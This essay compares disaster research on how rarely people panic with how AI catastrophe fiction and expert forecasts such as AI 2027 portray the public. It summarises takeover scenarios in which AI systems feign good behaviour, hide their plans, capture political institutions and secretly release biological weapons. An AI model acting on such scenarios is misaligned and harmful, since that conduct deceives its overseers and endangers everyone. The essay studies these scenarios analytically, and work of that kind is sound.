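# How People Behave in Disasters and How AI Catastrophe Stories Portray Them

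## What disaster researchers study, and why AI catastrophe raises the same questions

Disaster researchers are social scientists who study what people, organizations and communities do before, during and after disasters. Sociologists have led the field since the early 1950s, mostly in the United States, and their best-known finding is that people in danger very rarely panic. To panic, in this sense, is to flee or grab things out of acute fear, abandoning ordinary obligations to others. Catastrophe stories, including those in which machines cause the disaster, often show people panicking in this way.

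E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) is an early case. People live alone in underground cells, and one worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, light and conversation. When it breaks down, the main character opens her door and finds a tunnel full of people. They scream and crawl in the dark, fight around the bells that used to summon the trains, and sometimes push someone onto the live rail. Others stand in their doorways, afraid to stay or go. In *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* (1993), the sociologist E. L. Quarantelli called people running about irrationally "a favorite scene in disaster movies". By his account, real victims look for their relatives and friends, and survivors typically carry out more than 90 percent of rescues.

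In 2005 Hurricane Katrina disabled most of what New Orleans needed to function. Water covered about 80 percent of the city, and even high-rise buildings that stood almost intact were unusable because their basements were flooded and they had no electricity. Quarantelli described the response in *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council. Hospitals evacuated, hotels prepared for the storm and households decided for themselves what to do, largely without central direction. Looting did occur, which is unusual in disasters, but prosocial behaviour (action meant to help others) was "by far the norm". Quarantelli wrote before any systematic study of the storm had appeared and called part of his account educated guesses, so it deserves less weight than the decades of fieldwork that led him to expect what he saw.

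### How the field began

Samuel Prince wrote the first major empirical study, a 1920 doctoral dissertation on how Halifax, Canada, changed after a munitions ship exploded in its harbour. Pitirim Sorokin followed in 1942 with a more speculative book on war, famine and pestilence. Nobody built on either, according to Quarantelli's encyclopedia entry *Disaster Research*.

Disaster research owed its funding to war. During the Second World War, researchers surveyed the morale of bombed civilians, and afterwards American military planners wanted to know how their own population would react to a nuclear or biological attack. They could not observe one, so they paid academics to study tornadoes, explosions and floods. Tierney (1993), in *Disaster Preparedness and Response*, writes that the sponsors saw disasters as a "natural laboratory" for studying behaviour under extreme stress, and that they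 were probably wrong to see them that way.

The main project, which ran from 1950 to 1954 at the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago, made fieldwork the standard method. Charles Fritz, one of its researchers, had come from the wartime bombing survey. By 1961 Fritz was asking why large disasters produce "such mentally healthy conditions", a question that struck readers as odd. Fritz's paper, *Disasters and Mental Health*, was not published until 1996. A group at the National Academy of Sciences continued the work until 1963. That year Quarantelli, Russell Dynes and Eugene Haas founded the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University. They had picked the name on a flight home after getting their first funding, according to the center's obituary *Enrico L. Quarantelli, 1924-2017*. The Office of Civil Defense and the Air Force provided the early money, according to the University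 of Delaware's *A Half Century of Service and Scholarship* (2018). The center moved to Delaware in 1985.

The sponsors influenced what the researchers studied, but they did not dictate the findings, many of which contradicted what officials expected. Quarantelli argued in *Disaster Studies* (1994) that the early funders' practical concerns set a pattern of topics and methods that still prevailed. A funder worried about disorder after an attack will pay for studies of the first hours and days, which is the period the field knows most about.

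So disaster research began by extrapolating from events that sociologists could visit to one that no American city had been through. Anyone who asks how people would behave in a catastrophe caused by AI has to extrapolate in a similar way, and Tierney's doubt applies there too.

### How researchers gather the evidence

Disaster researchers' basic method is to reach the site quickly. *Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings* (Quarantelli, 1988) describes standby teams that train beforehand, carry prepared interview guides and arrive within hours of the impact. They can sometimes arrive before a hurricane hits or a slowly rising river floods. The Disaster Research Center had done more than 535 field studies by 1993, and *The Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware* (Cox, Kendra and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of quick-response deployments at about 700.

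Quarantelli found disaster victims easier to interview than people in ordinary life, because they were willing to talk and had no work to go to. Officials also dropped their usual barriers to interviews. He also thought that people remember disasters more vividly than routine events. But vivid memories can be wrong, and survivors have obvious reasons to remember having behaved well. The teams therefore compare accounts, watch what people do, and collect documents such as dispatch-room recordings and organizations' logs.

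Crime figures show why disaster researchers need several kinds of evidence. Recorded crime usually falls after a disaster. Quarantelli concedes that some of this fall would occur just because police are too busy to write parking tickets. But he points out that most kinds of recorded crime fall, and that surveys of residents, which do not depend on police records, show no surge in victims.

Surveys can also estimate what share of a city's population did or experienced something, which interviews with whoever is in the street cannot. After the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, the center's survey found that only 4.9 percent of the population reported great damage to the building they lived in, fewer than pictures of collapsed towers might suggest. However, household surveys tend to miss people whose households no longer exist.

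In recent decades researchers have also used security-camera footage, phone-location records and social media posts, which do not rely on memory. A camera can show a man running, but it may not show whether he is abandoning his family or looking for them, so researchers may not be able to tell whether he is panicking. Online posts overrepresent people who have a charged phone and a working network and want to be heard, and the posts may stop entirely in a crisis that knocks out the network.

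Researchers also cannot interview the people who died. If people who froze or fled blindly died more often than others, survivors' accounts would make the crowd look calmer than it was. If people who went back for a neighbour died more often, the same accounts would understate how much people helped each other. Witnesses, recorded calls and the places where investigators find bodies provide some of the missing information. The problem is small where most people survive, as in a typical flood, but it grows with the death rate, so it is worst in the events that most resemble the AI stories.

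Most of the studies also concern sudden disasters in the United States, whereas most disasters happen in developing countries. Quarantelli nevertheless listed some patterns that appear to be universal, including the predominance of prosocial behaviour. The Disaster Research Center, which people most often associate with findings about crowds, has spent most of its effort studying emergency organizations. *History And Current Activities Of The Disaster Research Center* gives this as the center's main objective, on the ground that earlier work had concentrated on victims.

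### Disaster, catastrophe and loss of control

Researchers have never settled on one definition of disaster. Quarantelli's encyclopedia entry defines it, in terms he thought most researchers would accept, as a relatively sudden occasion when a perceived threat seriously disrupts a community's routines and forces people into unplanned action. This definition doesn't require physical damage. When a derailed train near Toronto created a chemical threat, 215,000 people had to leave the suburb of Mississauga, and their evacuation would count as a disaster even if no gas had escaped. An AI system that stopped a city's payments or power could also cause a disaster without physical damage.

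A disaster also differs in kind from a big accident. At one Canadian factory fire, a researcher counted 348 organizations on the scene, including 31 fire departments and 41 churches, hospitals and schools. Most of the organizations had never worked together.

Quarantelli used the word catastrophe for an event more severe than a disaster, one that hits most of a community and its helpers at once. Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90 percent of the homes on St. Croix, so people could not move in with relatives nearby, as disaster victims usually do. Mexico City lost under 2 percent of its housing in the 1985 earthquake. In a catastrophe, local officials may be dead, cut off or without a building to work from, and neighbouring towns need help themselves. After the 2004 tsunami, some Indonesian towns had lost practically all their medical staff. Everyday life also stops nearly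 everywhere in a catastrophe, whereas 12,000 people went to the races in Los Angeles on the afternoon of the 1994 Northridge earthquake. Quarantelli added that national media spread more unchecked rumour in a catastrophe and that top politicians become directly involved.

He held that individuals behave much the same in catastrophes as in disasters, and generally well, while organizations do worse. If so, scale alone would not invalidate the findings about ordinary people. But few scholars had tried to describe catastrophes, and there are few cases to study. A simultaneous failure of computer networks across many cities could meet several of his criteria for a catastrophe, in particular the loss of outside help, without damaging any buildings.

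A technological disaster results from the failure of something people built, so someone can be blamed. People increasingly look for someone to blame after natural disasters as well. Quarantelli doubted that the category helped much in predicting behaviour during the emergency. He argued that a flash flood from a broken dam has more in common with a tornado than with a slowly rising river, because behaviour depends on how much warning people get.

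In *Disasters and Catastrophes*, Quarantelli (1993) predicted "a really new kind of disaster--a computer disaster". He gave a fire at a telephone switching center in Hinsdale, Illinois, as a preview. The fire cut voice and data links for more than half a million residents and business customers for two days to three weeks, at a cost of $200–300 million. He excluded deliberate sabotage from the prediction.

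AI adds possibilities that Hinsdale did not have. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An AI takeover is the narrower case in which AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against human wishes.

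People often conflate the two terms. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption would cause humans to lose control even if no AI gained it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both cases in which people passively cede control and cases in which AI systems actively undermine it. Ceding control over several years would not be a disaster in Quarantelli's sense, because it would not be sudden. He thought his observations applied less well even to droughts and epidemics.

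### Consensus and conflict

The distinction in disaster research that matters most for AI is an old one between consensus crises and conflict crises. In a consensus crisis, nearly everyone wants the same outcome, such as putting out a fire or finding missing people. In a conflict crisis, such as a riot or a war, some people mean to harm others. The sociologist Allan Barton classed both as collective stress in 1969, but most disaster researchers keep them separate, and most of their research is on consensus crises. Quarantelli separated them because conflicts tend to last longer and spread wider and, above all, because someone intends the damage.

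Looting shows how much behaviour can differ between a riot and a disaster. Quarantelli noted that in the American riots of the late 1960s, local residents looted openly, together and with their neighbours' support. In the typical disaster, the few looters are outsiders who act alone and in secret, and the community condemns them. The shops hold the same goods in both cases, so neither opportunity nor a stretched police force can explain the contrast.

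AI crises could fall on either side. If a faulty system shuts down a power grid, everyone wants the lights back on, and decades of research on blackouts and storms are at least relevant. A takeover attempt involves an opponent, but the people affected might still agree among themselves, as the residents of a bombed city may, and most of the findings on mutual help depend on that agreement. They might also disagree. The Singapore document lists deliberate human decisions to release highly agentic systems among the routes to loss of control, and a company or government that profits from a system may resist switching it off even when others beg it to.

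These questions matter in practice because people are planning for such events. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats societal resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb shocks from AI and recover from them, as one part of managing the risk. Planning for resilience requires assumptions about what the public will do, and Tierney warns against basing plans on disaster myths, the widespread beliefs about behaviour that field research contradicts.

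That leaves the questions of whether the stories are wrong about how people behave and whether the findings would hold if AI were the cause. Fieldwork on floods, fires and explosions can do much to answer the first. Fieldwork alone cannot settle the second, just as it could not settle a similar question that civil-defence officials were asking in 1950.

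## What people do in AI catastrophe stories

Most people in AI catastrophe stories carry on with their lives until it is too late, or wait indoors for news, rather than panicking. In a minority of stories, they organize and fight back. Screaming crowds appear more often in fiction than in the scenarios that AI researchers write as forecasts. Field research has little to correct in stories where everyone dies within hours, because these stories show little of how people behave.

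The stories fall into four depictions: chaos, paralysis, unawareness or contentment until too late, and organized resistance. Many authors use more than one.

### Chaos

Forster's tunnel scene in "The Machine Stops" is about as close as these stories come to panic in the strict sense. Shortly before that scene, Forster writes that "panic reigned" across the world, but he is describing people who pray to the Machine's instruction book. They are afraid, but they don't flee or grab anything. Even the tunnel scene is unusual, because Forster's people have given up even touching one another and so have few ordinary obligations left to abandon. He presents this as the result of a century of comfort rather than as a prediction about crowds in general.

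In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), an AI called the Entity corrupts the world's information and takes over one nuclear arsenal after another. People no longer know what to believe, unrest spreads, and a doomsday cult devoted to the Entity has recruits inside governments. The unrest has little effect on the plot, since one agent and a few friends decide the outcome.

*What failure looks like*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), gives public fear a larger causal role. In the second half of the essay, automated systems that seek influence behave well as long as this benefits them. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes a few of them fail. Their failure pushes other systems outside the conditions they were trained for, and the breakdown cascades. Christiano expects "widespread human failures in response to fear and breakdown of existing incentive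 systems" to make the cascade worse.

He does not say what those failures would be. He may mean that workers would stay at home because nobody can pay them, which isn't panic, or that they would desert their posts in terror, something disaster researchers have decades of evidence about. Either way, this is a rare expert scenario in which ordinary people's reactions help to cause the catastrophe.

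### Paralysis

In Sam Esmail's film *Leave the World Behind* (2023), two families share a house on Long Island while phones, television and navigation stop working. They mostly wait. One father drives off to find news, gets lost without GPS, and drives away from a woman at the roadside as she pleads with him in Spanish. A neighbour with a shotgun first refuses to give up medicine, then sells it for cash.

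In Sam Esmail's film *Leave the World Behind*, driverless cars pile up and block the road out, but the attackers are never identified, so the film only resembles an AI story. Near the end, the owner of the house suggests that someone has cut people off from information and fed them confusing signals, expecting a sufficiently divided country to destroy itself. Nobody acts because nobody knows what is happening or whom to trust. This attack would fail if people behaved well, unlike the attacks in most AI stories.

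### Unawareness and contentment

The people in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" have years of warning. The music develops a sighing noise, the artificial fruit goes mouldy and the bathwater begins to stink. People complain bitterly about each defect, then get used to it. No one understands the Machine as a whole, and the repair committee tells them it is dealing with the matter.

Christiano describes a similar drift in the first half of *What failure looks like*. AI systems become very good at whatever people can measure, such as profits or reported feelings of safety, and these measures gradually diverge from what people want. The public has "a vague sense that something has gone wrong". Populist movements push for poorly directed reforms, and a country that does slow down falls behind economically and militarily. Educated people reasonably disagree about whether things are bad at all,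 because for a while everybody is getting richer. There may never be a moment when most people agree that control has been lost, so there may be no emergency for them to respond to.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month forecast with two endings, gives the most detailed account of how the public behaves. The public is hostile to AI from early on. Ten thousand people protest in Washington in late 2026, and by July 2027 60 percent of Americans disapprove of the leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, while 25 percent approve. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo suggesting that OpenBrain's newest AI is working against the company. One in five Americans then names AI as the country's most important problem, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. A committee of company and government representatives nevertheless votes 6–4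 to keep using the AI.

In the ending where the race continues, the public's anger fades. The AI's successor gives excellent advice, new medicines arrive every week, and politicians are generous to people who lose their jobs. People who still warn of a takeover have lost credibility because earlier predictions of AI disaster did not come true. Even suspicious people tend to mellow after long conversations with the AI. By 2029, anyone who is unhappy can enjoy astonishing entertainment or "post angry screeds into the void", and most choose the entertainment.

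In one ending of AI 2027, the AI silently infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few survivors. AI 2027 gives two reasons why people would not have resisted: the AIs had captured the political institutions, and people had come to trust them more with each week that passed without treachery.

Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people for their scenario. But a few players in an exercise cannot show how millions of people would respond to unexpected prosperity. Kokotajlo and colleagues also say their forecast is much less grounded after 2026.

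People who warn of disaster were already being discredited in AI catastrophe stories before *AI 2027*. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines years in which driverless vehicles and military drones cause accidents, but smarter systems turn out to be safer. By the time an AI is clever enough to feign good behaviour, everyone who predicted disaster has a record of being wrong. Ordinary people barely figure in Bostrom's takeover scenario, in which the AI hides its plans for a long time and then launches a strike that could wipe out humanity all at once.

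People also have little to do in Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), in which an AI helps start a war between the United States and China and releases biological weapons.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe an AI, Sable, that secretly spreads a cancer-causing virus. People pull together against the common threat, much as disaster researchers would expect, and put more and more computing power into the search for treatments. Their effort fails to save them and strengthens Sable, as the AI intended.

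In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe Sable's expansion as "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" among the plausible ones. They write that they could have skipped most of the middle by having the company tell Sable to improve itself. Yudkowsky's pessimism about people mainly concerns what they do before a catastrophe. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes a 2022 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard".

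### Organized resistance

In the *Terminator* films, the public is at first unaware of the danger. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Sarah Connor dreams of parents and children at a playground just before a nuclear blast. In the third film (2003), people notice only that their computers are failing. The military is about to switch on Skynet to fix the failures, but Skynet is the AI causing them. Survivors later resist. In the first film (1984), a soldier from the future explains that the machines rounded them up for disposal until John Connor taught them to storm the camp fences.

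Much of Daniel H. Wilson's novel *Robopocalypse* (2011) is about how people organize. An AI named Archos turns cars, domestic robots and other machines against their owners in a coordinated attack. Strangers in several countries then work out how the machines move and what stops them. Refugees gather at Gray Horse, an Osage community in Oklahoma, which becomes the base of an army. The army marches on Archos in Alaska with help from robots that have broken free of the AI's control. Wilson's survivors behave much like the people in disaster research, at least in forming new groups and taking on tasks they had never done before.

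Both stories depend on an enemy that leaves many people alive for months or years. *AI 2027* doesn't allow this. Resistance in its scenario is political and happens while people still have some power. It says that in December 2027 an openly hostile AI would still be taking a risk, because humans could probably "pull the plug". The public's behaviour therefore matters until about the end of that year and makes almost no difference afterwards.

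Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has objected that the scenario gives people too few defences. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, an online discussion of the objection, includes the proposal that individuals should have locally run AI that is loyal to them. Kokotajlo replied that in the race ending humanity never learns how to make AI loyal. In this dispute, people's ability to resist depends much more on solving that technical problem than on their courage or willingness to cooperate.

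### Do the stories assume panic?

People in AI catastrophe stories mostly do not panic. When the word appears, it often describes insiders. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet's operators try to pull the plug "in a panic". In *AI 2027*, the AI safety community is "panicking" in July 2027, while investors pour billions into start-ups. Christiano writes of panic among military leaders who find that the machines are ignoring their orders. In each case the word means alarm or a hurried decision, a looser sense than the one disaster researchers use.

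A better test is to ask how much the outcome would change if everyone in the story stayed fairly calm and helped people nearby.

| Story | What most people do | If everyone stayed calm and helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The Machine Stops" | Adapt to each defect, then fight in the tunnels | Fewer die in the tunnels, but nobody can repair the Machine |
| *Leave the World Behind* | Wait, and distrust strangers | The attackers' plan may fail |
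| *The Final Reckoning* | Riot, or join a cult | Less unrest; the agents still decide the outcome |
| *Terminator* films | Know nothing, then fight | No change on the day of the attack |
| *Robopocalypse* | Know nothing, then organize | Many already do |
| *What failure looks like*, slow version | Feel uneasy and push for the wrong reforms | Little change, as there is no clear emergency |
| *What failure looks like*, sudden version | Fail at their tasks out of fear | The cascade might be smaller |
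| *AI 2027*, race ending | Protest, then relax | No change once the AI has control |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Cooperate to treat a disease | They already do, and it helps the AI |
| *Superintelligence* and Clymer's scenario | Notice too late | Little or no change |

Research on panic contradicts *Leave the World Behind* and Christiano's cascade more than the other stories. In most of the expert scenarios, the public can't affect the outcome because the AI acts in secret, moves faster than institutions can, or kills people before they have time to respond. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) even has society handle AI more competently than he expects. The outcome is still worse than he expects because he also makes the technical problem harder.

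These stories are not evidence that the public would be irrelevant. A writer who wants the plot to reach a takeover has to keep several billion people from interfering, and a secret plague is a quick way to do it. The expert scenarios also contain testable claims about behaviour, though not about panic. Bostrom and *AI 2027* both assume that false alarms make people discount later warnings. *AI 2027* also assumes that prosperity ends public hostility to AI within about a year, and that a government can ignore a public that mostly wants to negotiate. Evidence about warnings, trust and political pressure is more relevant to these claims than evidence about crowds.

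### What studies of disaster films found

Disaster films fit the premise better than AI scenarios do, though less uniformly than their reputation suggests. Quarantelli took them seriously because most people have never been in a disaster and must get their ideas about one from somewhere. Quarantelli's *The Study Of Disaster Movies* (1980) reports on a pilot project and the gap between what the researchers intended and what they achieved. *Disaster Myths and Reality* (Paul, 2016) quotes several of its observations. The films showed huge amounts of physical destruction and concentrated on white, middle-class characters, although poor people and minorities are more vulnerable in real disasters. Often a junior expert saw the danger coming but failed to convince complacent superiors, like the safety researchers in *AI 2027*.

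Quarantelli returned to the subject in 1985, and Jerry Mitchell and colleagues updated that work in *Catastrophe in Reel Life versus Real Life* (2000). They checked eleven films for five common disaster myths and found mixed, often inconsistent messages rather than simple repetition of the myths.

Paul looked at eight blockbusters, from *The Poseidon Adventure* (1972) to *2012* (2009), and found panic flight in several, including *Independence Day*. But running from an alien death ray is sensible, and running alone does not establish panic, whether on film or in security-camera footage. Paul also counts the crowds crossing into Mexico in *The Day After Tomorrow* as a case of the mass-evacuation myth, even though the northern United States is freezing solid and staying would be fatal. The officer in *Titanic* who shoots at passengers and then himself is a better example of breakdown, but he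 is one man. Counting scenes like these as myths probably overstates how much panic the films contain.

A critic at Splice Today thinks that mass panics are much rarer in American films than they used to be. In the critic's view, films of both the 1950s and the 1970s treated the public as largely stupid and in need of saving, but only the 1950s films supplied capable leaders to do it. This is one critic's impression, unsupported by a count of films, but it fits recent AI stories, in which the public is more often deceived than hysterical.

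### "Panic" in the news

News reports reach people who would never watch a disaster film, and they are presented as fact. In *How crowd accidents are reported in the news media*, Feliciani, Corbetta and colleagues (2023) collected 372 reports of 188 crowd accidents between 1900 and 2019, from 26 news sources. They ranked the words in each period by how many reports used them and by how often they appeared in total.

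In news reports of crowd disasters, "stampede" ranked at or near the top almost throughout. "Panic" reached the top ten only in the reports from 1900 to 1979, where it ranked tenth.

"Stampede" is not much better. The Oxford dictionary defines it by the flight of panic-stricken cattle, but in many fatal crowds people are packed too tightly to run, and they suffocate. Journalists used the word somewhat less in Europe and the United States than in India and Pakistan, and less for sports events than for other gatherings. In recent years "crush" has begun to replace it.

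Feliciani and colleagues also ran the reports through a language model that assigns an emotion to each short passage. Fear dominated, and its share grew over time. This method measures the tone of the writing, which can be frightening even when the reporter describes the crowd accurately. Their word counts have a similar limit, as they acknowledge, because only reading each report can show whether a word was wrong for that accident. Rogsch and colleagues (2010), whose earlier study they summarize, compared the words with the events in 127 accidents and found that reports often misused both "panic" and "stampede".

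Replacing the word "panic" may not achieve much. In a survey by Lügering and colleagues (2023), people pictured selfish, hurried crowds whether the researchers wrote "mass panic", "mass accident" or "mass disaster". Scientists have also contributed to the confusion, and Feliciani and colleagues trace much of the use of "panic" in research on crowd movement to one influential simulation paper from 2000.

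People use the word "panic" loosely, so it is hard to tell how often any of these writers mean actual panic. Auf der Heide writes in *The First 72 Hours* (2004) that people apply the word to "virtually any type of fear, flight, or uncoordinated activity".

News coverage of natural disasters seems more accurate. *Quick Response Report #117*, a study of reporting on Hurricane Georges, found that the coverage was largely accurate, though it tended to dwell on looting and price gouging. Researchers had found much the same after Hurricane Gilbert ten years earlier.

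### Why drama favours breakdown

A film has about two hours to tell its story, and a cooperative public creates little conflict to fill them. If neighbours have already dug out the survivors, the hero has no one left to rescue. A crowd running towards the camera immediately shows that the danger is large and that people are afraid, whereas a queue for drinking water needs explaining. The media scholar Mikkel Fugl Eskjær, whom Paul quotes, argues that films follow their own norms and have no obligation to follow scientific fact. On that view, it is a mistake to judge them as if they were textbooks.

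Quarantelli noticed that disaster films usually end around the time the impact ends. They therefore leave out much of the sheltering, feeding and improvised organization that comes later.

Screenwriters can use the fear of panic even if nobody on screen panics. The disaster scholar David Etkin, quoted in YFile, York University's news site, points to the stock line "You can't tell them the truth. It will cause mass panic." The line lets a writer keep the public ignorant and leave a handful of characters to save the world. Real officials have also believed that the truth would cause panic. AI stories don't need this excuse for secrecy, because the AI itself is hiding.

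Forecasters face some of the same pressures as screenwriters. The *AI 2027* team had the blogger Scott Alexander rewrite its material "in an engaging style", and a scenario has to hold readers to the end to persuade them. But forecasters also want each step to look likely, and a contented public is more believable than a hysterical one. They can also cover a year of contentment in a single paragraph.

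Samantha Montano, a disaster researcher interviewed in Script Magazine's *Beyond Spectacle*, suspects that violent, chaotic scenes in fiction affect how people think about real disasters. The 1938 radio broadcast of "The War of the Worlds" is poor evidence that a story alone can set off a mass panic, though people still cite it as proof.

Another effect, apathy, may matter more for AI stories. Quartz's *Disaster movies are much too pessimistic about the future of humanity* suggests that films about total destruction could make viewers apathetic because the threat seems too big for anyone to do anything about. Quartz presents this as a possibility, not a measured result. If it is right, a scenario in which public protests fail and everyone then dies could discourage the readers it was meant to alarm.

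## How often people panic

How often people panic in disasters depends heavily on what counts as panic. Extreme fear is common, since most people in a burning building are very afraid. But researchers have struggled to find clear cases of people fleeing so desperately that they abandon those they would normally protect.

In *The Sociology of Panic*, Quarantelli (2001) sorts most definitions of panic into two groups. The older definitions describe it as extreme and groundless fear. The word comes from the Greek god Pan, who was said to terrify people when nothing was threatening them. The other definitions describe panic as flight in which people set aside even the strongest social norms, as when parents leave young children behind to save themselves. Many writers also require the behaviour to be irrational. *Panic and Human Behavior in Fire & Emergency Situations*, from the international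 fire-service association CTIF, quotes one definition that combines "terror, confusion, and irrational behavior" and another that centres on selfish competition.

These definitions can give very different rates of panic for the same event. *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters* (Aguirre, 2025) describes a preliminary look at hundreds of YouTube videos of the earthquake that struck Mexico City in September 2017. The videos show people running from buildings that they had good reason to think would collapse, so counting everyone who fled as panicking would give a high rate. Only three or four people out of hundreds (around 1 percent) were screaming or crying uncontrollably, and nobody attacked anyone.

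Irrationality is especially hard to measure because investigators know afterwards which exit was open and how fast the fire spread, while the people inside did not. In *Beyond ‘stampedes’*, Barr, Drury and colleagues (2023) object that the word "panic" implies an overreaction, when it is often unclear what a reasonable reaction would have been. The strict sense of panic, in which people abandon their obligations, at least describes something witnesses can see. Disaster researchers mostly mean this when they call panic rare. They are a small minority of those who study anything called panic. Aguirre guesses that 5 percent or less of the research literature concerns flight from danger, and that most of the rest concerns panic attacks and mass hysteria.

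### The closing exit

Quarantelli's main condition for panic flight is that people think they can still get out but may soon be unable to. The crew of a sunken submarine or miners trapped behind a rockfall see no way out, so they don't panic in this sense. Forster's tunnel scene fits the condition well, since his people are fighting over the bells used to summon trains.

Mawson (2005) quotes the psychologists Janis and Leventhal, who in 1968 described "perceived entrapment" as the belief most likely to cause wild flight and trampling. This seems to contradict Quarantelli's view, but the two are compatible if "entrapment" means having a way out that is closing but still open.

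The condition is partly true by definition, because nobody can run for an exit that they don't believe exists, but it still matters for interpreting the field studies. In *Panic*, Clarke (2002), also a sociologist, quotes a letter in which Quarantelli wrote that nearly 700 field studies had turned up "a very few marginal instances" of anything resembling panic. Clarke concedes that nobody has surveyed disasters in a way that would yield a statistic. Most floods and tornadoes also don't leave a crowd competing for an exit that is closing. Panic could therefore be very rare across 700 disasters and still be fairly common in the few where people were competing to get out. Fires and crushes are the most informative cases for this reason.

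### Fires and crushes

On Memorial Day weekend in 1977, about 1,200 people were in the Cabaret Room of the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Southgate, Kentucky, when staff found a fire elsewhere in the building and began telling customers to leave. The room had three exits. A handful of people tried the front exit, which led to another part of the club, but turned back when they met smoke and flames. The others lined up at the two side exits and filed out calmly until smoke and fire entered the room. Then some people screamed and pushed, and some jumped over tables and chairs. About 165 people died, all of them near the side exits, according to Clarke.

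Clarke argues that few of these people panicked, since they didn't hit those in front of them with chairs or drag them aside by the hair, and that more would have survived if they had hurried sooner. This is a very strict standard for panic. Someone who shoves a stranger out of the way to reach a door has already dropped an ordinary obligation, even if he does nothing more violent.

The sociologist Norris Johnson's detailed work on the fire is better evidence. Johnson found that most people stayed orderly even while others were pushing, and that helping was more common than aggression. Staff looked after their customers. Some patrons went back into the burning building to search for relatives, and one of the surviving evacuation maps shows somebody re-entering. *Where the Smoke Was Coming From* (Young, 2024) uses these maps and the surviving police statements to build a computer model of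 the evacuation.

Johnson and William Feinberg also found that people in larger groups were more likely to die. Aguirre and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2003 fire at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island, which killed 100 of the 465 people inside. People who had come alone had the lowest death rate, and groups of four or more had the highest. Thick, toxic smoke filled the building in under a minute. Many of the women were near the stage while the men they had come with were at the bar, and they moved in opposite directions looking for each other. Researchers disagree about why group size matters, but one would not expect larger groups to have higher death rates if fear had made people forget their companions.

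Survivors of the Station fire often said that the people around them had panicked but that they had not. These accounts cannot all be right, and another of Clarke's cases also shows that the word "panic" is unreliable in testimony. American Airlines Flight 1420 broke open and burned after landing in a storm at Little Rock in 1999. One passenger told investigators that "panic set in", then described how he and several other men had pulled a hole in the fuselage wider. He let a flight attendant and six to eight other people out before he left.

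Johnson also became known for studying a concert by The Who in Cincinnati on 3 December 1979, at which 11 people died. Newspapers called it a stampede. About 8,000 people were waiting outside, far more than the entrance could handle, and about 25 of them fell after the doors opened. The people nearest to them tried to form a protective ring, but those further back could not see what had happened and kept pushing. They were trying to get in, not to escape, so their pushing could not have been panic flight, whatever they felt.

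In a dense enough crowd, people's intentions have little effect on what happens. In *Evacuation Dynamics*, Schadschneider, Klingsch and colleagues (2008) quote the engineer John Fruin, who observed that at about seven people per square metre a crowd behaves almost like a fluid. Shock waves can lift people off their feet and carry them three metres. Schadschneider and colleagues therefore want to replace the word "panic" with "crowd disaster".

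People do sometimes turn selfish, and *Panic and the Breakdown of Social Order* (Johnson, 1987) explains this as unregulated competition. People come to believe that civility is no longer required and that everyone may legitimately compete for an advantage. One of Johnson's examples is the 1985 run on the Home State Savings Bank in Cincinnati. A depositor who hears that a bank may fail, and sees others withdrawing their money, has a good reason to join the queue even though doing so makes the failure more likely.

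For a long time, even some sceptics of mass panic accepted the Bethnal Green disaster as an exception. On 3 March 1943, 173 people, 62 of them children, died on the stairs of the London underground station, which served as an air-raid shelter. The official inquiry concluded that people had mistaken British anti-aircraft rockets for German bombs and lost their self-control. The nearest bomb that night fell two miles away, so their fear seemed groundless.

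Barr and colleagues examined all 85 transcripts from that inquiry and found that only a small minority of witnesses had mistaken the sound. About 1,500 people entered in ten minutes, down a dim, uneven staircase with no central handrail. A woman and a child fell near the bottom, and several hundred people above them kept coming in as they would have on any other night, because they did not know the way was blocked. Barr and colleagues set out to test objections to the panic account, and survivors of a crush that killed children have a motive to deny losing control. But the witnesses spoke within two weeks of the disaster, and their account, unlike a misheard rocket, explains why people kept pressing forward after the fall.

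### Two radio broadcasts

On 30 October 1938, CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio play of "The War of the Worlds", in which news bulletins describe a Martian invasion. The psychologist Hadley Cantril studied the audience in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940) and estimated that about six million people heard the play and more than a million of them were frightened. He concluded that the listeners who panicked lacked "critical ability".

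Quarantelli disputes that this amounts to panic. Even taken at face value, he writes, the data show that only 12 percent of the audience gave any credence to the idea that the play was news. Cantril's own figure was about 28 percent, but neither figure measures how many people fled. The book took its stories of flight from newspapers, not from its survey, and hardly acknowledged this. The newspaper reports turned out to be mostly sensational anecdotes. In *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic* (2013), the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow doubt that the audience was so large. A ratings service telephoned about 5,000 households that night, and only 2 percent reported listening to the play. Pooley and Socolow add that newspapers had a motive to embarrass radio, which was taking their advertising.

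A similar broadcast in Sweden led to a better survey. In November 1973, Swedish radio ran a fictional news programme about an accident at the Barsebäck nuclear power station, which had not yet opened. Within an hour, other media were reporting widespread panic, and the next day's newspapers described people fleeing. Some of the rumours, including one that Denmark was evacuating thousands of people, began with the fictional programme, and journalists passed them on to one another.

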